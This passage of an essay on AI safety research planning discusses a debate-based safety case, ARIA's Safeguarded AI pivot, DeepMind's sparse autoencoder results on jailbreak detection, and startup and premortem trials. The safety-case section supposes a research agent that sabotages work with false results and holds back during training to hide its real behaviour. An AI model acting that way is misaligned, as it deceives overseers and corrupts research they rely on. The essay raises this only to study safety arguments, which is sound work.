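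Shimi wanted alignment researchers to keep borrowing methods from science and engineering. But he warned that most of the checks that make those methods reliable are missing, because nobody can experiment on an AI system that does not exist yet, or improve a safeguard by using it on one. He therefore thought researchers should state explicitly how each piece of work is supposed to produce knowledge about future AI. In effect, he was asking them to surface the assumptions behind their methods as well as their plans.

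Shimi also looked to theoretical computer science, which suggests how people can know something about a system before it is built. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof covers programs that nobody has written yet. It is limited as a model for alignment because it applies only to what fits its definitions, and nobody has a precise definition of an honest AI.

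Most alignment research relies on experiments with current models instead, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to future ones. DeepMind's evidence for continuity concerns abilities, so it does not settle this. Nate Soares worries about a "sharp left turn", in which abilities carry over to new situations but good behavior does not. Even if test scores followed a smooth trend, a supervision method could stop working once the model became better than its supervisor at finding the method's flaws.

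Jacob Steinhardt has argued for parts of both views. In "Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different" (2022), he observed that adding more of the same thing can produce new behavior, as when enough uranium packed together starts a nuclear reaction. Soon afterward, in "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far", he argued that experimental findings often survive such changes if researchers think carefully about which findings should carry over and what might prevent it.

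Researchers can partly test this as they go. A group with a lie detector for today's models could write down how accurate it expects the detector to be on the next generation, then check when those models arrive. If the detector keeps working through several generations, the group has some reason to rely on it for the next one. If its accuracy falls each time, the group has a fairly clear signpost that its premise, that the detector will work on later models, is failing. The test provides much less evidence about systems several generations away.

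DeepMind's plan also includes stress tests, in which a separate team tries to show that an assumption in an alignment plan is false. The team may build a model with a particular flaw to see whether the safeguards catch it. This gives researchers evidence about a failure before it occurs on its own, though a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than one that training produces.

### Writing the safety argument first

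Another approach is to start with the safety case that people would want to make when a dangerous system is ready, and see which parts are missing. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. For current models, Shah and colleagues think the right argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. That argument depends on ability tests, which become less useful over time, and they warn that it may soon stop applying.

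Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched a replacement in "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" (2025). They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that honest answers win because false ones are easier to attack.

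The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims, none of which anyone can yet fully support.

| Claim | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debating | It might hold back during training, so that the training never reaches its real behavior |
| An agent that debates well is mostly honest | A dishonest debater might win with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find |
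| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Its work may differ from its training, and further training may not correct it fast enough |
| The work can tolerate some errors | In some jobs, a single false result could do severe harm |

All four are load-bearing, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the argument would have a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴). If the second had only a 50 percent chance, the total would fall to 36 percent, and work on the other three could not raise it above 50. The sketch helps researchers decide where to work, even when their probabilities are rough.

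It also turns vague hopes into research tasks. A group can do little with "make the agent honest", but it can start work now on "find rules for debate under which a hidden flaw does not help the liar". Some of this work is theoretical, of the kind Shimi had in mind. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited computing power settle a much larger class of problems than the judge could alone. The result holds for any perfect debaters, including ones that nobody has built. Real agents will not be perfect, so the first two claims in the table remain open.

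How strong each claim must be also depends on the others. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 tasks a month, and sabotage would require at least 100 false results. An agent that is honest 99.5 percent of the time produces about 50, so the company has some margin. But if the agent also maintains the software that guards the company's models, where one false result may be enough, 99.5 percent is far too low. The company would have to make the agent more honest or keep it away from that job.

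Researchers do not need a signpost to find out whether a debate can expose a hidden flaw. They do not need to know when a dangerous agent will arrive, or to recognize it in advance. They can look for the evidence themselves, as Fischbach's students do with early experiments. In this respect the method suits open-ended research better than ABP's third step does.

It does not tell a company when the argument has to be ready, so the company still needs some measure like METR's to set its deadlines. The sketch also assumes that developers will train the agent roughly as they train models now. If a different kind of AI becomes dominant, much of the work on debate and much of DeepMind's plan could become irrelevant. Only someone watching for that change would know to stop.

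## How two AI safety research efforts handled doubtful assumptions

In 2025 Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research program funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), canceled an £18 million grant competition because AI was advancing faster than the program's director had expected. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for studying what happens inside an AI model. Neither group describes using a formal method such as ABP, but both published enough of their reasoning to show which premises they had stated and how they came to doubt their plans.

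### What Safeguarded AI took for granted

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the program's original plan to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. AI would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, along with a precise statement of what counts as safe. The AI would then search for a proof that a proposed controller keeps the chance of harm below a set limit. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

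The work had three parts. One group of teams would build tools for writing the models and checking the proofs. A single machine-learning organization would adapt the best available AI systems to write the models and proofs. Other teams would apply the results to industries such as energy and telecommunications.

Dalrymple was unusually open about some of his premises. He presented each part of the program as a challenge to a specific doubt, such as the claim that provably safe AI could never compete economically. After early feedback, he scheduled the first grants for applications earlier, so that people who knew the industries could say what they needed before others built the tools.

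He even put numbers on his premises about international agreement. He thought the parties competing to build advanced AI might agree to use it only behind gatekeepers if they came to believe two things: that this would end the dangerous period within 15 years, and that it would give them more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. An appendix models the choice as a game between two players. It assumes that restricted AI yields only a fraction α₀ of the full value for T years, after which nothing is lost, and it discounts later benefits at 5.33 percent a year. For a constant stream of benefits, the fraction a player keeps overall is then

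α = γ^T + α₀(1 − γ^T), where γ = 1/1.0533

Dalrymple estimated that people at the time expected 30 years at 3 percent, or about 23 percent overall. He hoped a successful program would change this to 13 years at 6 percent, or about 54 percent, which in his model makes cooperation a rational choice. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait, since 30 years at 6 percent would still give only about 26 percent. The argument therefore depended heavily on the premise about time, as anyone who read the thesis could see.

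Dalrymple's premise about AI progress was much harder to see. He expected AI to become far more capable, and he planned to build on models close to human level. But he took for granted that those models would need specialized training before they could write formal models and find proofs, and he devoted a third of the program's structure to that training. The thesis ends with three open questions: how to get started quickly, how the teams should exchange requirements, and whether the UK could attract a strong enough machine-learning group. These questions leave out whether AI companies would produce the same abilities anyway. If they would, ARIA had much less reason to pay for that group, so the assumption that they would not was both implicit and load-bearing.

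In April 2025, ARIA came close to stating its assumption that it needed a specialized team. Its call for machine-learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants for the main grant to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on each objective and predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. The answers would have shown roughly how much a specialized team could add. ARIA wanted them in order to choose a team, but it could also have used them to decide whether to fund one at all. The call did warn that ARIA might "choose to fund zero teams", though only if it lacked confidence in the applicants.

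### Stopping the selection, and what a signpost would have added

ARIA had split the money into two phases. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and one organization would then receive £18 million. Applications for the large grant were to close on 1 October 2025.

Shortly before they closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. That November, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend over four or five models. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default".

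Even so, Dalrymple had not thought of canceling the competition. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

Dalrymple was already following the evidence, so a formal signpost would probably not have given him new information, but it could have helped him decide when to act. ARIA could, for example, have decided in April to reconsider the competition if the next two leading models beat its forecast. Depending on when those models came out, the review might have happened before applications opened on 25 June and spared applicants a summer's work.

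A rule based on two models would sometimes raise a false alarm. If each model has an even chance of beating a fair forecast, two in a row will do so 25 percent of the time, and five in a row only 3 percent. The true figures are less clear-cut, since a forecast that is too low tends to stay too low until someone revises it. Two models are still enough to justify a review, because a review takes little effort, but it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence before canceling an £18 million grant.

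METR's time horizon was also an indirect signpost for this program, because it mostly measures performance on software tasks, and Dalrymple needed AI that could model power grids and prove things about them. The baselines ARIA requested from applicants were a more direct signpost. ARIA could have run those tests itself on every new model, starting in 2024.

The delay cost ARIA fairly little money. It had set aside at most £1 million for the preparatory grants, about 5 percent of the £19 million it planned to spend on machine learning. Applicants without a grant also lost time. If Dalrymple had reached the same conclusion a year later, ARIA might already have spent much of the remaining £18 million. Staged funding limited the loss because ARIA was willing to stop between stages.

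It is harder to tell whether the decision was right. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The test's designers estimated that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks to do this. The result supports Dalrymple's view of how fast AI was learning to write software, but it is weaker evidence that general models can do the formal modeling he had in mind.

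### New goals for Safeguarded AI

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. Under her thesis, the £18 million goes to the tools. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and Ammann wants the tools to let large numbers of agents produce software with proofs that it is correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

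Ammann also reports that a second premise had weakened. International agreement on gatekeepers no longer looked likely to come in time, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple had stated this premise precisely, including how many years and how much economic value agreement would require. But he did not say what event would show that agreement was becoming unlikely, and Ammann doesn't name one either. Stating a political assumption precisely does not make it easy to monitor, and the Army's planners had the same trouble with their premise about global stability.

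The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program describes a third failure. ARIA had worked from the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says rapid progress proved this false. It canceled the next competition for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, but existing projects will run to their planned end.

ARIA says its conviction in the program's vision has not changed. But the original thesis aimed to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and the new one does not, so the program changed some of its goals as well as its methods. The teams building the tools kept their contracts and objectives throughout because both versions of the program needed the tools. Their work was in effect a hedge against a change of plan, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

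The new thesis is more open about its uncertainty over AI progress. Ammann asks whether the program should assume that leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", and says the program will keep monitoring whether alignment methods still work as models improve. She does not say what result would change the plan, so the monitoring is not yet a signpost in ABP's sense. She also asks whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, which gives ARIA a natural date for checking both questions.

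### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

The premise behind sparse autoencoders was public from the beginning. It concerns neurons, the small units in a neural network that each produce a number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, had hoped to understand a network by finding out what each neuron responds to, but some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

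The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons could store three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is part of all three patterns, so it is hard to interpret by itself. But if only one concept is present, the two values together identify it.

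A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a list x of numbers from inside the model and turns it into a much longer list f, in which each entry should stand for one concept and nearly all entries should be zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from f. In a common version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

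where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many concepts at once. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them.

Anthropic (2023) gave the premise as its reason for using the method, writing that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The accompanying announcement, *Towards Monosemanticity*, described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science. Many researchers took up the approach. At one point, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

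### Google DeepMind's test

By 2025 the same team wanted to know whether its work on sparse autoencoders was proving useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with difficult safety problems, it should already be able to compete with simpler methods on some useful task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

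The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, using weights learned from labeled examples. The other detectors used only one or a few of the concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found. The researchers expected these to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a detector with fewer concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

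The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one concept could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 concepts could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

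Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other negative results were appearing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several of the apparent advantages of autoencoders. This was not fully independent confirmation, because two members of the team also worked on the DeepMind study. But the team do not seem to have been looking for a negative result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method to compare against. Later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those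 features.

DeepMind's team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but it did not claim to have proved that the method had failed. Smith and colleagues thought it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and they pointed to a recent variant that had made real progress on known problems.

The method had also helped them notice accidental differences between their sets of harmful and harmless prompts, such as how often a prompt ended in a bracket. They still recommended it for exploring a model's unexplained behavior, where researchers do not yet know what to look for and so cannot label examples for a probe.

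In the 2025 study, Smith and colleagues doubted that sparse autoencoders were close to finding a model's true concepts, and were unsure that such concepts exist. They thought a rough understanding might be enough for tasks such as detecting deception. So the team later changed its goal from explaining models completely to explaining them well enough to be useful. It called this approach "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem and uses the simplest method that helps.

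### A challenge to the premise about neurons

The DeepMind test showed that the autoencoders were disappointing, but that could be true whether or not neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the premise that they do, but in October 2026 he made the most prominent attack on it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. They published no other such case, and he knows of none. He also found that the network's last layer was confusing largely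 because of the network's design. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons whose original job grew into related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and later "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response to include.

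Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as autoencoders do. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. The topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

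This is good evidence that earlier researchers judged many neurons too harshly, but weaker evidence that whole models are easy to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92 percent of the neuron activity they studied in one model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried this on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each of those neurons, a researcher would still have to work out what they do together.

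People who still see a need for methods like sparse autoencoders can also point to Linsefors (2026), who argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that a model's layers read from and add to. DeepMind's detectors worked from that list. If Linsefors is right, the premise is false for neurons but true in a place where researchers often use autoencoders. DeepMind's Neel Nanda, who helped write up the negative results, found Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

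### A stated premise that nobody regularly checked

The premise about neurons was explicit, so a search for hidden assumptions would have added little at that level. It was also vulnerable in ABP's sense, because model designs keep changing and Anthropic had already shown that design affects how easily people can understand neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes that earlier work, in which a different kind of neuron raised the share people could quickly make sense of from 35 to 60 percent.

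The share of neurons that are interpretable could have been a signpost. Researchers could have applied the same test to each new generation of models and returned to neurons if the share rose high enough. OpenAI's automated method rated about 1.7 percent of one model's neurons interpretable in 2023, and Cammarata's figure for 2026 is about 90 percent. These figures can't be used as a signpost because they come from different tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to changes in the models and how much to changes in the tools.

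The field did check the premise in a way, but only because a minority who disagreed with it kept studying neurons. Others continued to treat it as settled. As late as August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) started from the statement that each neuron contributes to several features.

The less visible assumptions concerned the evidence. Researchers assumed that a few striking examples from an old image network were typical, and that the inputs a neuron responds to reveal its job. A group might have found both assumptions by asking what its belief about neurons depended on. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah could have looked for a second example of their circuit.

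Interpretability researchers did sometimes say what would follow if a premise failed. In July 2024, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, warned that the field would be "back to the drawing board" if models did not combine concepts by simple addition. In November 2026, Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reported evidence against a version of that assumption. Adding a single pattern to a model's internal numbers at four different strengths made the model do four different tasks. Hewitt observes that researchers use such ideas to build their intuitions as well as to make testable predictions. This may be why an openly stated premise can go unchecked for years.

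### Comparing the two efforts

| | Safeguarded AI | DeepMind's sparse autoencoder research | The premise about neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the doubt | The program's director | The team using the method | Researchers still studying neurons, including one who had helped find the original evidence |
| How long it took | Over a year and a half from the first thesis | About a year and a half from Anthropic's 2023 paper | Two to three years from that paper |
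| Known cost of the delay | At most £1 million in grants, plus applicants' time | No published figure | No published figure |
| What changed | Means and some goals | Means, and later the goal | Means, for those whom the evidence persuades |

In both cases, people who knew the work well raised the doubt, and some of them had reasons to want the premise to be true. This is weak evidence against the worry that only outsiders can find such problems. But the suggestion to act on what Dalrymple knew came from someone outside his team.

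ARIA could act quickly because a few people controlled the budget and a deadline forced them to review it, whereas no one controls the field of interpretability. DeepMind could move its own staff, but a signpost for the premise about neurons would have required someone to run the test every year and other laboratories willing to respond to the result. ABP leaves planners to decide who will watch each signpost, which is easier in an army than in a research field.

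Both examples are known because people publicly changed their minds. A group that never notices a false premise leaves no such account, and one that checks a doubtful premise and finds it sound has little reason to write about it. The two efforts therefore cannot show how often research rests on false premises. They also cannot show that ABP would have exposed the false premises in these two cases sooner, since no similar program used it.

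Hindsight makes the missed assumptions look more obvious than they were. Someone who read Dalrymple's thesis in early 2024 could have listed dozens of things that might go wrong, and "AI companies will not do this for us" might have been far down the list. A fairer test would be to have analysts mark the vulnerable assumptions in current research plans and then see which ones fail.

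## What trials and funding comparisons show

Finding a false premise is worth the effort only if the group then does better work than it otherwise would have. The outcome of one project cannot show whether it did. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that following a single plan over the years would not prove that a planning method works "unless there is a competing parallel plan".

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 percent probability that a method works, and that a working method would raise a project's chance of success from 40 to 50 percent. If one project uses the method and succeeds, the funder should raise the probability that the method works only to 56 percent (0.5 / 0.9). To learn much more than that, the funder would need many projects that use the method and a similar set that don't.

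No published trial seems to have made this comparison for ABP or for open-ended research programs. The closest evidence comes from startups, short exercises with students and engineers, and funders that give scientists different amounts of freedom.

### Startup founders who learned to test their assumptions

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues randomly assigned 116 Italian startups to one of two versions of a ten-session course. All founders learned how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. In one version, they also learned to work out why their idea should succeed, derive hypotheses from that theory and test them rigorously. Over about a year, the founders who took this version performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were not more likely to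 drop out early.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three new ones, for a total of 759 firms. The same instructors taught both versions of the course, and both groups used the same tools, including surveys, interviews and a one-page chart of how a business makes money. The founders trained in the scientific approach had to explain why the entries on their chart should produce value and what would show that they were wrong.

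One trained founder in London sold consumer electronics. He believed his customers knew little about technology and only wanted their problem solved, so he expected advertising solutions to work better than advertising products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as the answer for particular devices. These cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards grew to a third of his business. In ABP's terms, he had found a load-bearing assumption and tested it cheaply.

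Research assistants phoned each firm about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They counted a change as radical if the firm greatly altered what it offered or whom it served. The table gives the difference between trained founders and the comparison group.

| Trial | Firms | Chance of ending the project | Average number of radical changes | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
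| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The effect on ending projects is the most convincing because it was in the same direction in every trial, and chance alone would rarely produce the combined figure (P = 0.001). Trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

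The revenue figure is much less certain (P = 0.03). Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successful firms can change the average a lot.

The average number of radical changes hardly differed between the groups, but trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues call this more "focused" changing of direction. It would reassure anyone who fears that stating assumptions makes people cling to them or keep changing direction.

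The finding on changes of direction has varied, though. The 2020 paper reported more changes. An earlier version of the larger study, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer, and the published version reports more firms changing once and fewer changing repeatedly. Fewer than 50 of the 759 firms made more than two radical changes, so the result for repeated changes depends on a small group. The trials are good evidence that trained founders became more willing to stop and weaker evidence that they changed direction better, and there is little sign that they became rigid.

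Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple decision rule, which they worked out after seeing the data. A founder has some minimum chance of success, T, below which an idea is not worth pursuing. Let p be the chance that the founder gives the current idea, and q the chance that the founder expects the next idea to have. Then the founder

- commits to the current idea if p > T
- changes to the next idea if p < T and q > T
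- stops if both p and q are below T.

They think training raises T, the chance of success a founder requires before committing to an idea, because founders who have written down a theory notice how many ways it could be wrong. Suppose the current idea has a 25 percent chance of success and the next one 35 percent. A founder who requires 30 percent will change to the next idea, while one who requires 40 percent will stop. If the chances are instead 35 and 45 percent, the founder who requires 30 percent will commit to the current idea, and the one who requires 40 percent will change. Raising T can therefore lead to more stopping or more changing, depending on how promising the founder's ideas are.

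They also think that a theory helps founders rank their ideas in advance and try the best ones first. If those fail, the remaining ideas look worse, which would explain why trained founders seldom changed direction repeatedly. A research group may not have this advantage. Its second idea often comes from the failure of the first, as in the work Adam Shimi called productive mistakes, so nobody could have ranked it at the start.

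### Whether the founders stopped too soon

A course that made founders too critical would also increase the number of abandoned projects. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) examined this possibility in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, using data on the 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. The larger study also included these firms, so the results do not independently confirm that training leads founders to abandon more projects, but they do include outcomes from about five years later.

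| | Trained founders | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project within 66 weeks | 45.3% | 31.8% |
| Ended it within about five years | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Launched a venture from it | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Average number of new projects started since | 0.81 | 0.48 |

By the end, the trained group had abandoned slightly fewer projects than the comparison group. This suggests much of the early difference came from founders ending projects that would have failed anyway. The later differences in survival and launches, especially survival, are small enough that they could be due to chance.

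Two senior consultants from an Italian startup incubator also scored 330 of the founders' original pitches without knowing which course the founders had taken. The projects that trained founders ended had scored no better than those the comparison group ended. This is some evidence that the trained founders were not abandoning good ideas, although the pitches predated the course and the ideas may have improved since.

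Among projects still active after 66 weeks, 20.2 percent of those in the trained group and 9.9 percent of those in the comparison group had obtained outside money. These figures overstate the benefit of the training, because trained founders had already dropped more of their projects. If the dropped projects are included, the figures are about 12 and 7 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

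The figure for new projects bears most directly on research, where people who stop one line of work usually start another, but it is fragile. Researchers reached 81 percent of the trained founders for the later interview and 67 percent of the others. Seven trained founders reported more than four new projects each, while nobody in the comparison group reported more than three. Without those seven, the trained founders' average would be at most about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the other group.

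Even if the course clearly helped founders, that would not show that listing assumptions was the reason. The course taught them to build a theory, derive hypotheses, test them and evaluate the results, and Coali and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out what each part contributes. According to *What Happens When Entrepreneurs Think Like Scientists* (2026), an account of a trial with 132 startups, trained founders also relied less on technical co-founders and personal connections when they built their teams. Training may therefore help a company by changing who works there, which may have little to do with its hypotheses.

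A trial with agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania comes closer to separating the effects of the training's parts. The comparison group received training based on gathering evidence, according to Bocconi University, whose researchers took part in the trial. Coali and colleagues report that entrepreneurs who also learned to reason from a theory did better economically. Stating why a plan should work is the part of the training most like surfacing assumptions, and the result gives some support to doing it as well as collecting data.

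### Training before a business has settled its direction

A startup with a settled product resembles an operational plan more than an open-ended research program does. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) therefore provides the most relevant result for research. It analyzes the 261 firms in the London trial by how settled each business already was. Before the course, founders estimated how likely they were to change the business radically, on a scale from 0 (certain to change it) to 100 (certain not to). The average was 56.

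Over nine months, training had no clear effect on revenue for the firms as a whole. But for firms with an average score, revenue was about 13 percent lower than in the comparison group, while for firms with a score of about 83 it was 38 percent higher. The estimated effect is

−1.1558 + 0.0184 × score

on a logarithmic scale, so it changes from negative to positive at a score of about 63. The percentages are rough, because the analysis uses the logarithm of one plus revenue and many of the firms earned little or nothing.

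Novelli and Spina think that training led founders to ask different questions depending on whether they had already settled their main choices. Those who had settled them used the training to improve the details, while the others reopened everything, including what to sell and to whom. In the meantime, the comparison group took whatever opportunities came along. Trained founders who had not settled their main choices also became less certain about future revenue. The founders' confidence and experience did not explain the pattern.

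The unsettled firms seem to have become less committed, which delayed them. This is nearly the opposite of the fear that assumption-surfacing methods fix a direction too early. A research group that is still choosing its question might react the same way and spend its first months doubting everything. That could be valuable for a group with five years of funding but disastrous for one that has to show results after nine months.

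The result needs a separate test because Novelli and Spina developed their explanation after finding the pattern. It is also hard to reconcile with the larger study's estimate that training raised revenue in London by about €12,000. That estimate was imprecise, and the difference may come from a few firms with high revenue, which affect an average of euros more than an average of logarithms. Still, the result is better evidence than the 2009 study of startups in Shanghai because the founders did not choose their own training.

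In another trial, reported in *Design-Based and Theory-Based Approaches to Strategic Decisions*, Gambardella and Messinese followed 308 early-stage entrepreneurs for about a year and a half. One group learned to test theories about the future, another learned to design and shape the future they wanted, and a third was the comparison group. Both trained groups committed to their ideas more often than the comparison group. This result makes it harder to claim that stating a theory mainly leads people to quit, although training could increase both commitment and stopping if fewer founders remained undecided.

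All these founders had advantages that many researchers lack. They had already identified a problem, could talk to customers within days, and could use revenue as a rough measure of success. The results therefore apply best to the parts of a research program that researchers can test soon, such as whether a dataset is good enough, and less well to a premise like "present methods of training AI will continue".

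### What experiments say about the premortem

Articles about the premortem often say that imagining a project has already failed makes people 30 percent better at finding the reasons. Gary Klein helped spread this claim in a 2007 article, where he wrote that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%" and cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

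Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they thought it might happen. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were correct. If a team finds 13 possible causes of failure instead of ten, the extra three may include the one that matters, or they may be trivial.

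Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

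Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, as planners often are. But the students did not carry out the plan, so nobody could tell whether their new confidence was more accurate. A procedure that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would have produced the same result. Klein, who helped test the technique, also invented it.

Veinott's group later ran two smaller experiments. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a university's email security breach. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In the other experiment, with 43 students, groups did not lose measurably more confidence than individuals working alone. That is mildly encouraging for a researcher without a team, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real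 difference.

An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) is more informative because it measured the quality of the answers. The 101 participants were experienced program managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The fuse would let the torpedo explode near its target instead of on contact. A panel of senior faculty scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

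The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the serious problems that had surprised people in the real project behind the exercise. This is good evidence that a premortem can uncover hidden premises in an engineering plan. However, the judges could compare the answers with a historical record, which doesn't exist for a research question that is still open. A panel judging the risks to open research might dismiss the most important one as implausible.

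Organizations that use the premortem also report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors who work at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, and concluded that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. The review shows that busy teams will keep using premortems for years. It is weaker evidence that the teams would otherwise have missed those risks, because the site does not seem to have assigned premortems to projects at random.

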